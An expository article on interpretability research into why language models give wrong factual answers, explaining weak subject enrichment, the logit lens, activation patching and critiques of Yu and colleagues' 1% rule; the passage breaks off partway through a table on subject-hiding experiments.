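# Weak subject enrichment as a source of factual errors in language models

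## How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A model that predicts well has learned many facts from its training text, so it can correctly complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It also completes such sentences with wrong words, often just as fluently. Weak subject enrichment is one proposed cause of these errors. According to this proposal, a model processing the name in a question loads what it has stored about the named subject into an internal vector, and some answers are wrong because it loads too little.

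Researchers in this area split a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. If the question is who owns Beats Music, the subject is Beats Music, the relation is its owner, and the attribute is the answer, Apple. They need access to a model's internal vectors, so they study models with published weights. Most of the models they study have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

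### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. A stack of layers (48 in that model) then revises the vectors.

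Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer revises a vector by adding to it. For the vector x at a given token position, layer l does this:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads at that position, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The running total x is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes into it unless a later layer cancels it. The final vector is the sum of the embedding, every attention output and every MLP output, so an experimenter can remove one term and see what happens to the answer.

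An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each available position, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. In GPT-style models, a position can receive information only from itself and the positions to its left.

An MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by another matrix:

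m(l) = W₂ σ( W₁ ( x(l−1) + a(l) ) )

Researchers often interpret a feed-forward layer, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, as a memory. Each row of W₁ responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and a strong response adds the matching column of W₂, which is the stored content, to the layer's output. If the incoming vector represents a name, the content may be facts about the person or thing named.

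Because of the left-to-right restriction, the last subject token is the only position within a name that has access to the whole name. Suppose for simplicity that "Beats" and "Music" are one token each. The position of "Beats" has no access to "Music", so the full name is available only at "Music". The model predicts the next token from the vector at the end of the prompt, at "by", so attention heads, which are the only components that can move information between positions, must carry what the model holds about Beats Music from "Music" to "by".

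### Reading a vector and replacing a vector

At the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A further function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same output step to a vector from the middle of the network:

LogitLens(x) = LayerNorm(x) W_U

LayerNorm rescales a layer's output before the model's output matrix turns it into a readable ranking of vocabulary tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, and found that GPT-2's middle layers often held a decent guess at the next token, which later layers refined. The method can work because all layers add to one shared stream, so changing coordinates between layers would bring little benefit.

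The logit lens shows only some of what a vector contains, as nostalgebraist warned from the start. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that using it amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero, and reports that it was unreliable on several models. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very last layers. Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer, called the tuned lens, which works better, but studies of factual recall have mostly kept to the plain version. A token's high rank in the lens is decent evidence that the vector holds the information, but its absence is weaker evidence that the information is missing.

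The lens only reads vectors, so researchers change a vector to find out whether it matters to the answer. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with a vector from another run and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that layer's output overwritten by the saved one and compares the scores of "Rome" and "Paris". This is repeated for every layer. If overwriting a layer's output shifts the answer towards Paris, that layer handles the difference between the two landmarks. The result doesn't show that the layer handles the language of the sentence or the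 fact that the sentence is about a location, because both prompts share those. Setting an output to zero, called ablation, is cruder because it removes everything the output carried.

Copying vectors from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while copying them from a spoiled run into a good one tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two components must both work, restoring only one does not bring back the answer, but breaking either one ruins it. Disabling a component can also make it look less important than it is, because another component may make up for part of the loss (about 70% of it, in a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite).

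*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an early patching experiment on the largest GPT-2. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and then restored one vector at a time to its value without the noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that position, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Researchers have since moved away from this kind of noise, partly because small changes in its strength can determine whether it disrupts the answer at all. Still, the experiment suggested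 that the last subject token carries important information about the subject by the middle layers, and that MLP layers contribute most to it, though it did not show what that information is.

### The three-step account

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the whole process by which a model gets from a subject's name to an answer. They used the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took queries from CounterFact, a dataset built by Meng and colleagues, and kept only those that each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

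In their account, a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps. First, MLP layers in the early and middle layers add attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", a step called subject enrichment. The model has no access to "is owned by" at that position, so it adds many kinds of attributes, not just the owner. Next, information about the relation reaches the final position. Last, in answer extraction, upper-layer attention heads at the final position use the relation to draw the matching attribute from the enriched vector at "Music", and the model outputs "Apple".

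Geva and colleagues found evidence for the order of events by blocking attention. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen positions over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the network. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Part of the 60% drop has little to do with the subject, because GPT-style models rely on the first position of a text whichever token is there. When the researchers did not block that position, the largest drop for the subject was about 40%.

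They also checked in GPT-2 that the prediction depends mainly on the last subject token. When that was the only part of the name the final position could attend to, the prediction usually stayed the same. When the only part it could attend to was a different token of the name, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token to see what the final position receives from the subject. The top tokens were recognisably about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 22 included "NFL", "football" and "throws". For Iron Man, GPT-2's at layer 40 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

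They turned this impression into a number, the attributes rate. For each subject they retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with a standard search algorithm and kept those in which the exact name appeared, either in the text or in a title. That left about 58 paragraphs per subject for the GPT-2 queries and 54 for GPT-J. They cut the paragraphs into tokens and threw out duplicates, common words and very short tokens, which gave an average of 1,154 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J. The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 lens tokens that are among the subject's candidates:

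attributes rate = (top 50 lens tokens that are candidates) / 50

At the last subject token, the rate climbs through the layers and comes close to 50% in the upper ones. In those same layers, it is much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the name and at the final position. Most of the attributes found with the lens at the last subject token must come from the layers, because the rate is much lower in the name's input embeddings. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens, before any layer had acted, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. With only the best token of each name, it was 19.3% and 28.6%, so some tokens do carry associations of their own, as expected when a name contains the word "iPod".

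To find out which part of the layers supplies the subject's attributes, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers, and in a separate test did the same with the attention outputs. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at GPT-2's layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This suggests that the attributes come mainly from MLP layers. Attention may still be necessary, since each test covered only ten layers and heads in the other layers could still bring in earlier parts of the name.

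Some individual MLP contributions are consistent with this account. For example, one column of the second MLP matrix in GPT-2's layer 20 contributes strongly to the vector for Beats Music, and the lens maps that column to "Apple", "cloud", "software" and similar words. Geva and colleagues found such examples by hand and did not measure how common they are.

### From the enriched subject to the answer

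An enriched vector holds many attributes, and the model has to extract the one that answers the question. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the attention output at the final position, read through the lens, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. They found an extraction in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries and 76.7% of the GPT-J queries. MLP outputs at the final position met the same criterion for 31.3% of the GPT-2 queries and 41% of the GPT-J queries. When the final position could not attend to the subject's tokens, the attention extraction rate for GPT-2 dropped from 68.2% to 30.2%.

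The attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked item from the subject's vector. At the point of extraction, the correct attribute had an average rank of 999.5 in that vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Since the heads can recover an attribute ranked roughly a thousand places down, enrichment is a matter of degree, and it is hard to say where adequate enrichment ends and weak enrichment begins.

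In the experiment most relevant to the claim about errors, Geva and colleagues gave the attention heads of later layers subject vectors from an early stage (the embeddings, or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) instead of the usual ones. This imitates a subject about which the model has retrieved little information. The extraction rate fell by up to half. Doing the same at other positions lowered the rate less, which suggests that the vectors there are ready early, while the subject's vector needs many layers of processing.

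Many extractions still succeeded, though. One reason may be that attention heads also store facts. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the name to the attribute. One such head links "iPod" to "Apple". For such facts, a weakly enriched subject vector might not matter much.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks extraction down further by type of attention head. Some heads attend mostly to the subject and extract its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the question. Others attend mostly to the relation and promote many attributes that would fit it, such as the names of sports after "plays the sport of". Mixed heads do both. The model adds these contributions together, and its answer is the token they promote most in total. If this is right, a model could still produce an answer of the right type from the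 relation alone when its representation of the subject contains almost no information about it.

### Other models

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, and later work has found that the account broadly holds but its details vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They set the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero, five layers at a time, and scored the model's top 50 output tokens with a looser version of the attributes rate that also accepts near-synonyms. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the score the most in the majority of GPT models and in LLaMA 3.1 8B, while early attention outputs mattered more in most Qwen models and in LLaMA 3.2 3B. They also ran a test that put corrupted outputs back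 into a partly restored run, and its results pointed to the MLP layers in every family. They think this test underrates attention, because information can get around a single blocked attention layer. They do not know why the families differ.

Multilingual models also vary. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found that early MLP layers at the last subject token mattered in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM. Late MLP layers did much of the extraction in EuroLLM and XGLM. The relation's information did not arrive strictly before the subject's in any of the three models.

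Studies agree more about the early steps. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports patching experiments on the language models inside three systems that also accept images, in which recall again depended on early MLP layers at the subject's tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that the attribute becomes available at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B and at layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. The early build-up of information at the subject's tokens seems to be the best-supported part of the account, whichever component supplies that information.

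### From correct answers to errors

Geva and colleagues analysed only queries that their models answered correctly. They found that correct answers often depend on enrichment, which raises the possibility that some wrong answers come from a lack of it, but they did not test this. A model could also answer wrongly because its attention heads extracted the wrong attribute from a rich subject vector. How often each of these happens cannot be determined from correct answers alone.

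The attributes rate depends on the text researchers collect, which makes it hard to compare between studies. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, measured the rate on LLaMA-7B and ten instruction-tuned versions of that model, using the top 500 Wikipedia snippets for each subject. Their rates peaked near 30%. They attributed the difference from earlier figures to their snippets and prompts, which differed because the original data were not public, but the model was also different. Comparisons within the study are much more reliable, and all ten instruction-tuned versions had a higher rate than the original.

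The metric probably understates enrichment for subjects that training data rarely mention, though this is an inference that Geva and colleagues did not test. A subject with three Wikipedia paragraphs yields far fewer candidate tokens than one with 58, so fewer of the top 50 lens tokens can match, even if the vector holds everything the model learned about that subject. A low rate for an obscure subject could mean that its vector holds little information, that Wikipedia has little text about it, or both. The metric also counts any word that occurs in the collected paragraphs, so a match is not necessarily a true fact about the subject. GPT-2's lens list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes Jakarta but also Bangkok, which would count if it appeared in the paragraphs collected about him.

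An enrichment error is a wrong answer caused by weak enrichment, where the vector at the last subject token holds too little about the subject for the heads to extract the right attribute. An extraction error is a wrong answer that the model gives even though the vector holds the right attribute. The distinction comes from *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the first study to look at enrichment in wrong answers, which calls the two cases enrichment and extraction hallucinations. For example, if a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony", this is an enrichment error if the vector at "Music" held almost nothing about the company, and an extraction error if the vector held "Apple" but the heads extracted something else.

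## Measuring enrichment when the answer is wrong

To tell whether a wrong answer comes from weak enrichment, researchers have to examine the model's vectors while it produces that answer. Yu and colleagues did this for the chat version of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion), and counted how many errors were enrichment errors. Their name for these errors has since spread. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists "knowledge enrichment hallucinations" and attributes them to gaps in the lower layers' information about the subject. The counts are an early result on small models and depend heavily on the details of one rule.

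### The queries and the errors

The queries come from ParaRel, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". Yu and colleagues used only relations with one right answer per subject, such as native language, record label and capital city, which gave them about 80,000 queries. Their counts for twelve relations total 9,543, so the full set probably contains each fact in about eight wordings.

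For each query, they took the most probable capitalised token as the model's answer. They counted the query as correct if this token began the right answer, and as an error otherwise. They dropped a query if none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised. This removed different queries for each model and left 50,682 for Llama-2, 41,387 for Pythia and 32,477 for GPT-J, so the accuracies below are only roughly comparable.

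Some answers counted as errors are correct. In one of the paper's six examples, Llama-2 completes "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia", which is marked wrong because the dataset gives the answer as Germany. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. Other prompts are ambiguous. The dataset's answer for "Mountain City Four was formed in" is a place, but the model's answer, "December", is also a sensible way to continue the sentence. Yu and colleagues describe the wrong answers in enrichment errors as often nonsensical, and "December" is their main illustration.

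Letter case may be another problem. Yu and colleagues report keeping only answers that begin with a capital letter, yet two of their sample answers are "glove" and "protein". If queries like these stayed in the data, no model could get them right, because only capitalised tokens count as predictions.

### The 1% rule

The rule for sorting errors uses m(l), the MLP output in layer l, at the last subject token. The procedure for one wrong answer is as follows:

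1. In every layer, apply the logit lens to m(l), which ranks the whole vocabulary.
2. Find the rank of the right answer's token in each of these rankings.
3. Keep the best rank that the token reaches in any layer.
4. If the best rank lies outside the top 1% of the vocabulary, call the error an enrichment error. Otherwise call it an extraction error.

In symbols, an error is an enrichment error if

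min over l of rank( right answer, LogitLens(m(l)) ) > 0.01 |V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, so its cutoff is 320. Suppose it completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony". If "Apple" ranks in the thousands in most layers but reaches rank 200 in one of them, this is an extraction error. If the best rank of "Apple" is 900, it is an enrichment error, even though "Apple" is still ahead of about 97% of the vocabulary. Pythia and GPT-J have larger vocabularies and a cutoff of 502, so a best rank of 400 would count as an enrichment error in Llama-2 and as an extraction error in GPT-J.

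Yu and colleagues chose this rule after examining both correct and wrong answers. For the "vast majority" of correct answers, the right token reached the top 1% in at least one layer, while for many wrong answers it never did. They don't give the exact share of correct answers that fail the test, so we don't know exactly how often the rule leads to a finding of weak enrichment when the model had enough information to answer.

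The rule can also err in the other direction, counting a mistake as an extraction error when the model had loaded nothing useful about the subject, because it takes the best result from 32 layers (28 in GPT-J). If a token's ranks were random and independent, it would reach the top 1% in at least one layer 27.5% of the time with 32 layers and 24.5% of the time with 28. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but the names of large countries and cities probably rank high for many different subjects.

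### Shares of errors and layer-by-layer curves

The three models gave quite different results:

| Model | Queries scored | Accuracy | Errors | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (chat) | 50,682 | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 41,387 | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32,477 | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In Llama-2 and Pythia, most errors occurred even though the right answer had reached the top 1% at the subject. Enrichment errors were the majority only in GPT-J.

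Yu and colleagues also plotted how strongly each layer promotes the right answer. For the MLP layers they used the right token's lens score at the last subject token. For attention they used the output at the final position of the prompt, and measured how much it favours the right answer over the 100 other tokens that the MLP layers promote most at the subject:

attention score(l) = a(l) · ( e_right − e_others )

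Here a(l) is the attention output, e_right is the output vector of the right token, and e_others is the average output vector of the 100 competitors. A high score means the heads select the right attribute over its competitors.

The early and middle MLP layers contributed a lot of information about the right answer when the model answered correctly or made an extraction error, but much less when it made an enrichment error. The attention scores were lower for both kinds of error than for correct answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that attention heads cannot extract an attribute that the earlier layers did not supply, so weak enrichment makes extraction fail too.

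The MLP curves are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers had already sorted the errors by how highly the MLP outputs rank the right answer. The two groups were therefore bound to differ on nearly the same measure. The attention curves do not have this problem, but one would expect low scores whenever a model gives a wrong answer.

### The noise-and-patching test

A patching test offers a check that doesn't rely on the lens. Here the model answers the query wrongly, though, so there is no good run to copy from. Yu and colleagues produced a less wrong one by adding random noise to the subject's name. They measured how wrong a run is with

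y = log( p(wrong answer) / p(right answer) )

which is zero when the two answers are equally probable and about 2.3 when the wrong one is ten times as probable. The test has three runs:

1. Run the query as it is, save the internal vectors and compute y.
2. Add noise to the embedding of the name, keep only noise samples that make the answer less wrong, and compute the new value, y_noisy.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved vector from the first run, either an MLP output at the last subject token or an attention output at the final position. Compute y_patched.

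The effect of the restored vector is

effect = y_patched − y_noisy

If restoring one layer's output brings back much of the wrong answer's lead, that layer contributed to the error. *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, defines the effect as the log ratio after restoration minus y_noisy, the log ratio with noise. The published version subtracts y, the log ratio without noise, which must be a mistake. The noise lowered the log ratio from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, and restoring a single vector would rarely bring it all the way back, so the published formula would give mostly negative effects. The paper's heat maps show positive effects, reaching about 1.5 in Llama-2.

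The condition for keeping a noise sample also changed between versions. In the first version, the sample only had to lower the log ratio. In the published version, it has to bring the log ratio below 1, which Yu and colleagues describe as making the model prefer the right answer. That would actually require a log ratio below 0, because at just under 1 the wrong answer is still about 2.7 times as probable as the right one. The average log ratio after noise is 2.3, which suggests that they used the first version's looser condition. However, the same averages appear in both versions and may not have been updated when the set of queries grew.

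Even the strength of the noise is unclear. A footnote in the published version gives it as three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, but the appendix gives a standard deviation of 1. In the first version, the researchers say they raised the strength to 1 because the usual value, about 0.15 in earlier work on GPT-2, often changed the log ratio too little. According to the appendix, they added this noise only to the first token of the name.

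The results were similar in all three models. The largest effects came from MLP outputs at the subject in the lower layers for enrichment errors, and from attention outputs at the final position in the upper layers for extraction errors. This supports the 1% rule, since the rule uses no noise or patching and could easily have produced two groups with the same pattern of effects.

It less clearly supports weak enrichment as the cause. Noise only damages the name and cannot load a missing fact. After the noise is added, the wrong answer is on average still about ten times as probable as the right one. Restoring an early MLP output then increases that lead, so the layer promotes the wrong answer over the right one. A layer that merely failed to load the right attribute would not necessarily do this. To show that missing information caused the error, an experimenter would need to supply the information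 and see whether the answer became correct.

Yu and colleagues tried to correct the errors by fine-tuning the models so that MLP outputs in layers 20 to 25 promoted the right answer and attention outputs favoured it over the wrong one. On reworded questions that Llama-2 had originally got wrong, accuracy rose to 47.6%, against 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Because the training supplied the answers, this improvement does not show what caused the original errors.

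### Sorting errors by their patching effects

In the first version of the study, Yu and colleagues sorted errors by patching effects before applying the lens. Sorting first avoids the circularity in the published MLP curves. For each error, they compared the average effect of the lower half of the layers at the first subject token with that of the upper half at the final position. They called the error "early-site" if the lower layers had the larger effect and "late-site" otherwise. Of 6,097 Llama-2 errors, 31.9% were early-site and 68.1% late-site.

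The lens results matched this sorting. Lower MLP layers contributed roughly as much information about the right answer in late-site errors as in correct answers, and much less in early-site errors. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL showed similar patterns. This is probably the best evidence in either version that the two kinds of error differ, because here the sorting rule didn't itself create the difference in MLP contributions. It doesn't validate the 1% cutoff, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often the two methods put the same error in the same group.

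They also followed the two kinds of error through training, using 32 checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They sorted the finished model's errors by kind, then checked how much the lower MLP layers promoted the right answers at earlier checkpoints. For correct answers and late-site errors, these layers gradually learned to promote the right answer over roughly the first half of training. The upper attention heads began to pick it out only after that, and only for queries the finished model answered correctly. This order makes sense if extraction depends on enrichment.

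For early-site errors, the lower MLP layers' scores for the right answer became negative. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of knowledge about the subject, but we might expect a layer with no relevant knowledge to give the right answer a score near zero. A negative score could mean that the layer promotes competing answers, or could be a side effect of reading an early layer's output through the lens.

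The individual examples also need some caution. The published paper lists three enrichment errors by Llama-2: "April" for the country of the magazine Korrespondent (misspelled in the prompt), "Japan" for a Spanish pastry, and "New" for the headquarters of Asprey, a London jeweller. The first version of the paper lists the same prompts and wrong answers but attributes them to GPT-2 XL. A labelling error seems more likely than two models making identical mistakes.

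### Signs outside the MLP layers

If the two kinds of error are real, they should differ in ways that do not depend on how the researchers sorted them. Yu and colleagues tested this with three measures. Association is the inner product of the input embeddings of the subject and an answer, which indicates how closely the model links the two before any layer processes them. Robustness is the share of noise samples for which the wrong answer remains more probable than the right one. Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens.

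| Sign | Enrichment errors, three models | Extraction errors, three models | Early-site errors, Llama-2 | Late-site errors, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Robustness to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

The first two columns of figures are from the published version and the last two from the first version.

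Subjects of enrichment errors have weaker links to both the right answer and the wrong one. This is to be expected if the model has learned little about them, and Yu and colleagues do say that these subjects tend to be relatively unknown, though they did not check this against page views or mention counts. The link to the 1% rule may also be partly mechanical, because if the tokens of a name are themselves associated with the answer, the answer scores higher in the lens even before the model retrieves anything about the subject as a whole.

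Enrichment errors are also harder to undo with noise. The wrong answer stayed ahead of the right one in 86% of the noise samples, compared with 45% for extraction errors. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the right answer and is close to choosing it, so a small disturbance can be enough to correct the error. A complementary explanation is that in an enrichment error the wrong answer depends little on the subject, so adding noise to the name changes little. The size of the wrong answer's initial lead might also matter, but they report only its overall average.

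Yu and colleagues' published figures show lower entropy, and so more certainty, for enrichment errors, but their text says models are less certain when they make these errors. The text's claim agrees with other work that associates missing knowledge with high uncertainty. In the paper's first version, the early-site errors did have the higher entropy and the text already made the same claim, so it looks as if the figures changed and the text didn't. The differences are small and change direction depending on the sorting method, so high entropy is not a reliable sign of weak enrichment.

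The choice of models makes the entropies even harder to interpret. Llama-2 was a chat model, Pythia and GPT-J were not, and chat training strongly affects confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual queries. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%. Using the lens at the output position, they found that this confidence appeared only in about the last 15% of the layers, well after enrichment should be over. A wrong answer that follows weak enrichment can therefore be either confident or uncertain.

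### What the rule leaves out

The 1% rule tracks only the first token of the right answer, although enrichment loads many attributes at once. GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana is full of football terms. If it lacked his birthplace, a wrong answer about where he was born would count as an enrichment error even though the vector held plenty of information about him. A high enrichment share therefore shows that right answers were often not visible at the subject, but not that the model had loaded little about those subjects in general. The attributes rate that Geva and colleagues used roughly measures how broad a range of attributes the model has loaded. Comparing this rate between correct and wrong answers would have helped to distinguish a single missing attribute from weak enrichment overall, but Yu and colleagues did not do this.

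An answer can also rank highly without the model having loaded the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored her birthplace, or it may only be associating a Swedish-sounding name with Sweden. In the second case, "Sweden" could still rank highly at the end of the name. If the model then answered "Denmark", the rule would call this an extraction error, although the model had no fact about Lindgren to extract. ParaRel contains even more obvious cues, such as "Honda RA272 is produced by", where the answer is part of the name.

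The difference between Pythia and GPT-J is a particular reason to doubt the shares of enrichment errors. The two models are similar in size and accuracy, and both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, but 30.2% of Pythia's errors and 67.3% of GPT-J's are enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have less general world knowledge than more recent models. That could explain the gap with Llama-2, which was right about half the time, but it doesn't easily explain the gap with Pythia, which was slightly less accurate than GPT-J. Perhaps GPT-J stores its facts differently, or perhaps the lens works less well on its MLP outputs. The tuned-lens study found large differences between models in how well the plain lens works, so the second explanation seems at least as plausible. Until someone settles this, it's hard to use the rule to compare models.

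The 1% cutoff, roughly rank 500 for GPT-J and Pythia, is another weak point because no obvious change at that rank separates adequate from weak enrichment. Geva and colleagues found an average rank of 999.5, about twice the cutoff, for successfully extracted attributes. The comparison is imperfect because they ranked the attribute in the whole residual stream at the layer where the extraction took place, while the 1% rule takes the best rank in the separate MLP outputs of all layers. A few very bad ranks can also raise an average. Yu and colleagues report only the 1% cutoff. Repeating the count with cutoffs of 0.5%, 2% and 5% would show how far the shares depend on this choice.

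The rule checks each MLP layer's output separately, but attention heads read the whole residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers. Several layers could each contribute a little towards the right answer, making it available in the sum without putting it in the top 1% of any one output. The error would then count as an enrichment error even though enrichment had worked. The rule also includes every layer, even the last few. If the right answer first appears there, the heads may already have read the subject's vector, and an error caused by late enrichment would count as an extraction error. The rule leaves out attention outputs at the last subject token, although later work found that they matter more than MLP outputs in most of the Qwen models it tested.

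The lens can also miss information that the heads use. As *Steering off Course* (2025) points out, the lens shows only what a model's output matrix can turn directly into token scores. The heads apply their own matrices.

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, tried to measure how common this is. Gao took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and used the lens to look for the first token of each correct answer in the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, 85.9% of the correct answers never entered the top 10 before the final layer, and 64.7% never entered even the top 100. The top-10 figure was 93.4% for Pythia 6.9B, 71.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 27% for Mistral 7B. Gao concludes that the lens can't detect factual knowledge until it "crystallizes" at the end of the network. If so, a poor lens rank in earlier layers is weak evidence that a model hasn't loaded a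 fact.

The figures don't establish this, because the "correct answers" are the reference answers in the dataset, not the ones the models gave. Qwen, Llama and Mistral chose the right option for only 19% to 22% of the questions. Gao's method also assigns the final layer to every answer that never appears, so it can't distinguish an answer the model doesn't have from one that emerges late. And many TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, such as "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", whose first token contains no fact.

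Gao checked the result with a tuned lens, which gave nearly the same figure for Qwen, 85.7%. A fault in the plain lens is therefore a less likely explanation, but neither lens would show an answer that the model lacks. A missing answer is easily mistaken for a late one. On a control task, classifying the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, Pythia and Gemma 7B had a late-emergence rate of 100%, but Gao left them out of the comparison because they could not do the task without examples. The same objection applies to factual questions that a model cannot answer.

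Both measurements would be more informative with a separate count for correct answers. If most correct answers also stayed outside the top 1% of every MLP output at the subject, the 1% rule would be detecting a limit of the lens. If nearly all of them passed, as Yu and colleagues report without giving a figure, failing the test would be a useful warning sign, even if the exact share of enrichment errors still depended on the cutoff.

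## Errors that hardly depend on the subject

If a model loads little about a subject, hiding the subject's name should hardly change its output. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this without the logit lens on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. They found that about 84% of LLaMA-3's wrong answers depended less on the subject than its average correct answer did. Yu and colleagues found a much smaller share of enrichment errors in every model they tested. But an answer can also depend little on the subject because attention heads fail to carry the loaded information to the final position, so the 84% isn't a count of enrichment errors.

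### Sorting errors by hiding the name

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into prompts such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They used only four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each has one right answer, which a model can't easily guess from the person's name, whereas it can often guess nationality that way. They gave 12,293 prompts to the base versions of both models, which have had no chat training. A program extracted the name or date from each output and compared it with the database. If they didn't match, a larger language model judged the answer.

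They then sorted the wrong answers as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the output probabilities, p.
2. Run it again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and save the new probabilities, q.
3. Measure how far apart p and q are.
4. Compare this shift with the average shift for correct answers.

Errors with a smaller shift than that average are called unassociated, and the rest are called associated. The paper's example is Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that answers "Chicago" may be drawing on a real link between Obama and that city, which would make the error associated. "Tokyo" would be an unassociated error because it has no such link to him.

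The measure of the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both sets of probabilities with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(t) log₂( p(t)/m(t) ) + ½ Σ q(t) log₂( q(t)/m(t) )

The sums run over all tokens t. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if hiding the subject changes nothing, and 1 if the two runs have no possible output token in common.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
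|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
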